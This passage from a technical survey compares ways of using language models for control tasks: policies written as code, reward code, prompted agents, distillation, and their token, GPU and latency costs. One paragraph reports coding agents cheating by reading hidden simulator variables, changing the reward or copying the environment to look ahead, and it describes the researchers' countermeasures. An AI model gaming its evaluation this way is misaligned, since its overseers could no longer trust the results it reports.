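NoiseWorld is their main answer to this objection. The grids are random, and the prompt identifies the types of square only by number. The model isn't told which types are walls, which types can send the agent back to the start, or which types end the episode with a loss of 1,000 points. It can't have memorised these grids, yet it solved three of the five.

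However, the best NoiseWorld policies came from the first round, before the model had any feedback. This shows that the model could pick a suitable textbook algorithm for an unfamiliar grid, but not that it could improve a policy by studying the results. Point Maze is better evidence of learning from feedback, because its policies improved over several rounds. On the two unsolved grids, the agent had to visit two special squares in the right order before going to the goal. Neither PromptPO nor the standard algorithms discovered this rule. When Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill explained it in the prompt for one of these grids, the model wrote a nearly optimal policy.

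The MuJoCo results also count against memorisation as a full explanation. These tasks are among the most widely used in reinforcement learning, but PromptPO still lost on four of the six.

The comparison is also unequal because PPO starts from random weights, whereas Gemini starts with what it has learned about robots, diabetes and epidemics. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill acknowledge this and argue that a practitioner is free to choose either method. That is a good argument for somebody who just needs a working policy. But the count of interactions leaves out the model calls and the pretraining, so it doesn't show that the model learns more from the same experience.

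In a blog post on the work, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) warn that such tests will become harder to trust as more solutions appear online, and they recommend environments with randomly generated rules. A builder who has only a standard environment can change its layout or physics and see whether the method still finds a good policy.

### Letting a search choose the numbers

The failures on MuJoCo may say more about PromptPO than about policy code in general. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had Claude Opus 4.8 write only the structure of a MuJoCo controller, while a numerical search set its constants. The policy is

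action = clip(W × φ(observation, time))

Here φ is a list of quantities that the model selects as useful, such as the body's posture, its forward speed or a regular rhythm. The matrix W sets how much each quantity affects each joint, and "clip" keeps the result within the allowed range. The search makes small random changes to W and uses the returns to find better values.

On Inverted Pendulum, where PromptPO had lost to the standard algorithms, this method scored 1,000, one point for every step of the episode. The two-legged HalfCheetah robot covered 213 metres in 1,000 steps. Some other scores are less impressive than they look. For example, the Hopper robot moved only 1.5 metres but still had a return of 1,155, because the reward includes points for staying upright. Ahmed and colleagues also didn't compare how many interactions this method and others used on MuJoCo.

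In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) had OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, write the policy as a program. For the four-legged Ant robot, Codex first wrote a rhythmic gait that scored 2,292, and tuning raised this to 3,162. Codex then added planning, so that at every step the policy tries dozens of small corrections in a simulator and applies the best one. The final version averaged about 6,000, which Weng describes as typical of deep reinforcement learning. It still makes no calls to a language model, but it needs an accurate simulator while it runs.

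A search can also fill in parts of the program's code, not just its numbers. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) tested three ways of writing policies for simple games. A systematic search through short programs, with no language model, clearly beat a coding agent. The paper attributes this mainly to the agent's limited exploration, as it tested only about 540 policies. The best results came from having the agent write an outline and the search complete it.

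### Improving programs over many rounds

Ahmed and colleagues also tested policy code on six Atari games, this time letting Claude Haiku 4.5 write the whole program, constants included. After each episode, the model read a record of the game and revised its program, for up to 20 episodes. In Pong, an early version moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, and the paddle kept arriving late. The model changed the target to where the ball would be five steps later and made the paddle respond to smaller errors. The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next episode.

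Policy code beat ReAct with the same model on all six games. It also beat PPO, trained for 20 million steps, on three games and lost to it on the other three. These scores are each run's best single episode, so luck may have inflated them. The finished program took 11.4 microseconds to choose an action, compared with 1.29 seconds for ReAct.

Revisions often made the program worse. In 72% of the episodes, the program scored below the best so far in that run, so a builder should keep a copy of the best version.

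An *evolutionary search* keeps a population of programs, selects the better ones and has the model change or combine them. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method with GPT-4o on LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The best policy is a 59-line list of rules. It fires the main engine when the craft is high up and falling faster than 1.0, or near the ground and falling faster than 0.2. The policy succeeded, meaning it earned a total reward of at least 200, in 70% of episodes, compared with 60% for PPO. PPO's average reward was higher, at 214 against 144. Guo and colleagues scored programs on ten episodes during the search. If each percentage also comes from ten episodes, the difference in success is one episode.

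With about 45 model calls each, a method whose prompts described how episodes had failed and gave hints about the task reached an average reward of 67, while two methods without this information stayed below 10. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) also uses a model that accepts images to add an analysis of the agent's behaviour to the search, and reports results comparable to PPO's.

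The fairest comparison with standard algorithms comes from Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*. They gave coding agents and deep reinforcement learning the same number of simulation steps on 13 fluid-control problems, including steps from tests that the agents stopped early. The best program beat the best trained network on eight problems, matched it on two and lost on three. Model calls for Codex cost about $12 per problem.

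A coding agent can also cheat if it has access to the simulator's files. Garnier and colleagues therefore rejected any program that read hidden variables, changed the reward or copied the environment to look ahead. Weng had to remove map access and seed-specific rules from early policies for a shooting game. A builder should apply similar restrictions and test the final program on starting states that the agent hasn't used.

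Multiplayer games are harder because a good move depends on what the opponents do. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) tests each new program against a pool of earlier ones and adds it to the pool once it wins more than 60% of the time. This gives the model stronger opponents as the search continues, although a program could still lose to a strategy that never entered the pool.

### Images, language and long plans

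A program needs observations it can compute with. PromptPO excludes tasks with image observations. Ahmed and colleagues used separate software to turn each Atari screen into a list of objects with their positions and speeds, and Liang and colleagues' robots relied on neural networks to find objects.

Simple graphics are an exception. Codex wrote a program that finds the ball and paddle by colour and reaches the maximum score of 864 in the Atari game Breakout. Codex first worked out the strategy using positions read from the game's memory, then replaced those readings with colour detectors. Weng also ran Codex on 57 Atari games without human help. After nearly ten million steps, the median score from images was 0.81, where 1 is human level, compared with about 0.9 for PPO. This approach depends on objects having fixed colours and shapes, and Weng doubts that code without a neural network could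 recognise everyday objects in photographs.

Free text is also an obstacle for policies written as programs. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write policies for 16 one-player text games, such as Sudoku and Blackjack. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 when it chose each move itself at a high reasoning setting, although GPT-5.2 won five games to the programs' three, with eight ties. But the observations in these games have a fixed format that a program can parse. Lou and colleagues left out nine games in which players write freely, such as Mafia, where players have to persuade one another.

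WebShop would cause the same difficulty. A program can compare prices, but it would need a language model to judge from a product description whether sneakers suit rainy weather. The program could call a model just for that judgement and handle the searching and clicking itself. This would still require some inference, though less than asking the model for every action.

A program that only reacts to the current situation can also fail at tasks that require long plans. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where the player must cross several obstacles to reach a key, Codex scored 400 points with a fixed sequence of 86 moves. The sequence barely uses the observations, so it would probably fail if the game started differently.

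## Choosing an arrangement by cost and flexibility

A policy written as a program costs almost nothing to run, but somebody has to produce and test it first. The builder can start using a prompted model the same day but pays for every action it takes. Which is cheaper depends on how many episodes the agent will run before the task changes.

### Counting the cost

total = cost of building + number of episodes × cost per episode

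The cost of building includes model calls, computing time and people's work. People's work is easy to underestimate. *Eureka* cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error.

Suppose one arrangement costs B₁ to build and c₁ per episode, and another costs more to build (B₂) but less to run (c₂). Their totals are equal at

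break-even number of episodes = (B₂ − B₁) ÷ (c₁ − c₂)

Suppose a prompted model costs nothing to build and $0.50 per episode to run. A policy program costs $12 in model calls, about what Garnier and colleagues spent per problem, plus $500 in programmer time, and then almost nothing to run. The program becomes cheaper after 512 ÷ 0.50 = 1,024 episodes.

This assumes that both succeed equally often. If they don't, the cost per success is a better measure. For an agent that spends c per attempt, succeeds with probability p, causes a loss f with each failure and retries until it succeeds,

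cost per success = (c + (1 − p) × f) ÷ p

If each failure loses $1, an agent that costs $0.01 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $1.02 per success. An agent that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs $0.67 per success.

### What one episode costs

Take an episode of 50 steps in which each step adds 400 tokens to the context. At the end the context holds 20,000 tokens, but because every call includes the whole history, the model reads far more in total:

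400 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 510,000 input tokens

*Prompt caching* makes this much cheaper. The provider stores the part of the context it has already processed and charges less to read it again. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs a tenth of the normal input price on most models. The discount is larger on the newest models. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache.

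With caching, the agent pays to store each of the 20,000 tokens once and pays the reading price for the other 490,000. The table assumes that the model writes 100 tokens per step and that the 1.25 multiplier also applies to Fable 5.2. The GPT-6 prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

| Model | Input and output price per million tokens | Episode without caching | Episode with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
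| GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | $5.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | $4.28 | $0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 and $5 | $0.54 | $0.10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | $0.05 | $0.01 |

Once the history is cached, output can become the largest expense. If Fable 5.2 also produces 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per step, that adds $2.00 to the episode's cost, four times the total for everything else.

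Shortening the history can raise the cost. Feng and colleagues put only the last two steps and the current observation in the prompt, which here would take about 1,200 tokens per call and 58,800 per episode. A provider can reuse a stored context only up to the first difference, and a sliding window changes the prompt near its start at every step, so these tokens are charged at the full input price. On Fable 5.2 they would cost $0.47, compared with $0.30 for the whole history with caching. The window is cheaper than the full history in episodes longer than about 140 steps, or on a model with a smaller cache discount, such as Haiku 4.5.

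### What training the acting model costs

Zhang and colleagues trained their agents for 250 updates with 128 episodes each. With a limit of 50 steps per episode, that allows

250 × 128 × 50 = 1.6 million model calls

The real number was much lower. In their logs, complete ALFWorld runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model took between 576,000 and 592,000 steps, or about 18 per episode, because most episodes ended well before the limit.

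These calls run on the builder's own or rented GPUs because training has to change the model's weights. Commercial models are rarely an option here. OpenAI, for example, has closed fine-tuning to new users.

Feng and colleagues report 363 seconds per update for a model of this size on two H100 GPUs. Their 150 updates therefore take about 15 hours, or 30 GPU-hours. If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, one run costs about $90. Ten runs, to tune the settings and allow for collapses, cost about $900.

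Suppose the trained model then costs $0.01 per episode. If it replaces Fable 5.2, which costs $0.50 per episode, the savings cover the cost of training after about 1,800 episodes, or about 43,000 if the project also takes $20,000 of an engineer's time. GPT-6 Luna also costs $0.01 per episode, so replacing it saves nothing, and training would be worthwhile only if it raised the success rate.

### What a hundred million rewards cost

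A policy network may need 100 million training steps. If a language model scores every step, that takes 100 million calls. Even with a thousand one-second calls running in parallel, the scoring takes about 28 hours.

If the model writes reward code instead, the number of calls depends on the search, not on the length of training. Eureka's five searches produced 400 reward functions, and each one that executed needed its own training run.

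The table compares these with a reward model trained on half a million preferences, as in Motif. It assumes 500 input and 5 output tokens for each score or preference, and 5,000 input and 1,500 output tokens for each reward function.

| What the language model does | Model calls | Price with GPT-6 Luna | Policy training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores every step | 100 million | $5,250 | 1 |
| States preferences for a reward model | 500,000 | $26 | 1 |
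| Writes reward code | 400 | $0.50 | Up to 400, plus 5 on the final reward |

A builder would probably want a stronger model for the reward code, but even Fable 5.2 would cost only about $40. The training runs cost far more. Each of Eureka's searches took less than a day on eight GPUs, so five searches would take up to 960 GPU-hours and cost up to $2,880 at the same assumed rent.

Eureka's 400 training runs are practical because it uses IsaacGym, a GPU-based simulator that can speed up policy learning by up to a thousand times. With a slow simulator, they could take months, and the builder would do better with a method that skips unpromising candidates, such as CARD, or with a reward model, which needs only one run.

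Labelling can also cost less per token than acting. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait. A builder can label saved observations this way, but an acting agent needs each answer before its next step.

### How fast the agent can act

More money can buy more calls, but it can't make a single call arbitrarily fast. The time for one call is roughly

time per call = wait for the first token + output tokens ÷ tokens per second

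Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra* listing gives a latency of 1.9 seconds and a speed of 62 tokens per second. If the latency is the wait for the first token, a 100-token response takes 3.5 seconds, which allows about 17 actions per minute. Adding 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each action reduces this to about three per minute.

Smaller models respond faster, though still slowly for a game. Ahmed and colleagues' ReAct agent, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, needed 1.29 seconds for each action. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, so about 77 frames would pass in that time. In research the emulator usually waits for the agent, which hides the delay, but a robot can't pause a fall while the model responds.

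Suppose a walking robot needs new joint commands 50 times a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. Haiku's 1.29 seconds is about 65 times too long. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price, but even the full speed-up would only cut a 3.5-second call to 1.4 seconds. Parallel calls don't help either, because each decision depends on the result of the previous action.

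One call can return several actions. To cover 1.29 seconds, the model would have to supply 65 commands in advance, and the robot would carry them out without reacting to anything that happened meanwhile. This might work for a repetitive movement on a fixed machine, but not for a robot that has just stumbled.

### What can change without rebuilding

An arrangement is flexible if the builder can change the goal, the tools or other actions available, the kind of observation, or the rules of the environment without rebuilding the agent.

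| Arrangement | New goal | New tools | New kind of observation | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen direct policy | Change the prompt | Describe them in the prompt | Works if the model accepts it | Describe them, or let the agent take notes |
| Trained direct policy | Change the prompt, if the goal resembles the training tasks | Often needs more training | Often needs more training | May need more training |
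| Policy network with a reward model | New preferences and training | New training | New training, and often a new reward model | New training |
| Policy network with reward code | New reward code and training | New training | New training, but often the same reward code | New training |
| Policy code | Revise and test the program | Revise and test the program | Add a parser or detector | Revise it, unless the program learns the rules as it runs |

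The second row's flexibility is the easiest to overestimate, because a trained language model still accepts any prompt. Carta and colleagues' agent mostly failed with reworded commands, and Dilkes and colleagues' best Snake agent ignored the warning about poisoned apples. A builder should test prompt changes before relying on them.

A policy network can handle some new goals if the designer makes the goal one of its inputs. For example, if the network receives a target speed and trains on many speeds, the user can change the speed without retraining. The designer still has to choose the range of goals before training.

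Rebuilding can sometimes start from an existing policy. In one of Eureka's experiments, a simulated hand first learned to turn a pen to random positions. Further training with the same reward taught it to spin the pen many times in a row. A policy trained on spinning from the start couldn't complete a single cycle.

Flexibility can go into the cost formula as the expected number of changes:

total = cost of building + episodes × cost per episode + changes × cost of each rebuild

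If every change of goal requires another $2,880 reward search, and the resulting policy saves $0.50 per episode compared with a prompted model, the agent has to run at least 5,760 episodes between changes to recover the cost of each search. If the goal changes every week and the agent runs 1,000 episodes a week, the prompted model is cheaper, however long the project lasts.

### Calling the model only some of the time

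A builder can also combine a language model with a cheaper policy. If the agent calls the model for a share q of its decisions, the average cost is

cost per decision = q × cost of a model call + (1 − q) × cost of the small policy

Chen, Zhang and Zhu (2024), in *Efficient Sequential Decision Making with Large Language Models*, use a frozen model mainly at the start, while a small algorithm is still learning. At each step:

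1. The program picks either the language model or the small algorithm at random, according to their current probabilities.
2. The one it picked chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward.
3. The small algorithm learns from the result, even if the language model chose the action.
4. The program updates the probabilities, either on a fixed schedule that reduces the model's share or according to how well each has done.

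One test used an Amazon dataset in which the agent reads a product description and must pick a correct tag from 13,330. The combination earned an average reward of 0.336, compared with 0.054 for the baselines, and called the language model in only 1.5% of about 1.2 million steps. The small algorithm started badly, as expected with so many tags. The language model started well but never improved, and its early choices gave the small algorithm better examples to learn from.

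The gain was smaller on a second dataset, where the agent had to match a mention in a text to one of 311 concepts. The combination scored at least 0.171, the largest language model alone 0.124, and the small algorithm alone 0.118. The language model made 6% to 14% of the combination's choices. The smallest model took 52 times as long per choice as the small algorithm, so when it made 6.2% of the choices, the combination took about 4.2 times as long per decision as the small algorithm alone.

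In these tasks, each choice earns its reward at once and doesn't affect the next text, so a bad choice affects only one reward. In ALFWorld, a bad choice can leave the agent in the wrong room with the wrong object. The method also doesn't call the model more often for difficult texts, because the probability of a call is the same for every text at a given moment. An agent could instead call the model whenever the small policy gives its best action a probability below, say, 0.6. That works only if the small policy usually gives its best action a low probability when that action is wrong, which the builder can check on saved episodes.

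The language model can also prepare the small policy's input. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (Cai, Fu and colleagues, 2025) includes this "state perceiver" among four roles for language models. For example, a model could read a written fault report once and turn it into a few numbers, which a fast controller then uses for thousands of decisions.

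### Distilling the model into a smaller policy

*Distillation* trains a small model to imitate a large one. The large model attempts many tasks, a program keeps the successful trajectories, and the small model learns to produce the same actions in the same situations. After that, the agent no longer needs the large model.

SAGE's training began this way, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the large model. The student was still a large network, but the same data could train a much smaller one if the agent chooses its actions from a short list.

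The main cost is usually collecting the demonstrations. To get 3,000 successful trajectories from a model that succeeds 60% of the time, the builder needs about 5,000 episodes, which cost $2,500 at $0.50 each. If the copy trained on them costs $0.01 per episode, the savings cover that $2,500 after about 5,100 episodes.

A copy will make mistakes that the large model didn't, which lead to situations missing from its training data. The builder can reduce this problem by letting the copy act, having the large model choose an action for each situation the copy reached, and adding those choices to the data. The copy is also much less flexible than the large model, so a new tool may require new demonstrations.

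### Fast and slow controllers

In a robot such as SayCan's, the language model only chooses the skills, and a fast controller carries them out. Suppose each skill lasts ten seconds and the controller sends 50 commands a second. An hour of movement then requires 360 decisions from the language model and 180,000 commands from the controller. If each model call takes 3.5 seconds and the robot stands still during the call, it is idle about a quarter of the time. The program can avoid the pause by starting the call before the current skill ends, but then the model chooses the next skill using a slightly outdated observation.

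The controller must be able to keep the robot safe by itself, since a call to the language model may be slow or fail. It should also be able to interrupt a skill without waiting for the model, for example when somebody steps in front of the robot. A better language model can't make up for missing or unreliable skills, such as SayCan's skills for drawers.

This division keeps some of the flexibility of a prompted model. If the existing skills can carry out a new instruction, only the prompt has to change, but a new movement requires another controller.

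### From a task to an arrangement

The following questions start with the limits that money can't remove and leave the expensive options for last.

1. **Can the agent wait a second or more for each action?** If not, a language model can't choose every action. It can still choose among skills, or help to build a faster policy.
2. **Can a program read everything the decision depends on?** If so, try policy code, because a failed attempt may cost only a few dollars in model calls. Stop here if the program succeeds often enough on new starting states.
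3. **Is there a copy of the environment where the agent can fail thousands of times?** If not, use a frozen model, with existing controllers underneath if the task is fast.
4. **If the agent can wait, does a frozen model succeed often enough at an acceptable price?** If not, train an open-weight model, or distil a stronger one, provided the agent will run past the break-even point before the task changes.
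5. **If the agent can't wait, can a program measure progress?** If so, have the model write reward code for a policy network. If progress is visible only in images or text, train a reward model.

**A web assistant** that shops for its user can wait a few seconds per click. A program can compare prices but can't judge every product description, and real shops don't let an agent practise with thousands of purchases, so a frozen direct policy suits this task. According to Anthropic's figures, its browser tools add about 6,600 input tokens to a request, and an average web page has about 2,500. A task that reads 15 pages and writes 200 tokens after each would cost about $0.67 with Fable 5.2 and caching, or $0.22 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, not counting screenshots or hidden reasoning. Since the assistant can't undo a purchase by restarting the episode, the program should ask the user to confirm each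 order.

**A walking robot** can't wait for a language model to choose each movement. Its joint angles and speed are numbers that a program can read, so policy code is worth a short trial, although PromptPO did worse than standard algorithms on most of its simulated bodies. If the trial fails, the robot can practise in a simulator, where reward code can measure its speed and balance. The builder can start with one search for reward code instead of Eureka's five, and make the target speed an input to the policy network. A language model can then turn a request such as "go to the kitchen" into a series of walking commands for the finished controller.

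**A text game** usually has no time limit on moves, so the choice of arrangement depends on the game's text. ALFWorld describes rooms in a fixed format, which makes policy code a sensible first attempt. In a game where players negotiate in their own words, a program would miss most of what matters, so prompting a frozen model is the better start. If that model loses too often, a builder can train a model by having it play the game, since each game ends in a clear result. Prompting is still the better choice for a few dozen games, but a builder who plans to play a hundred thousand can probably justify training a small open-weight model.
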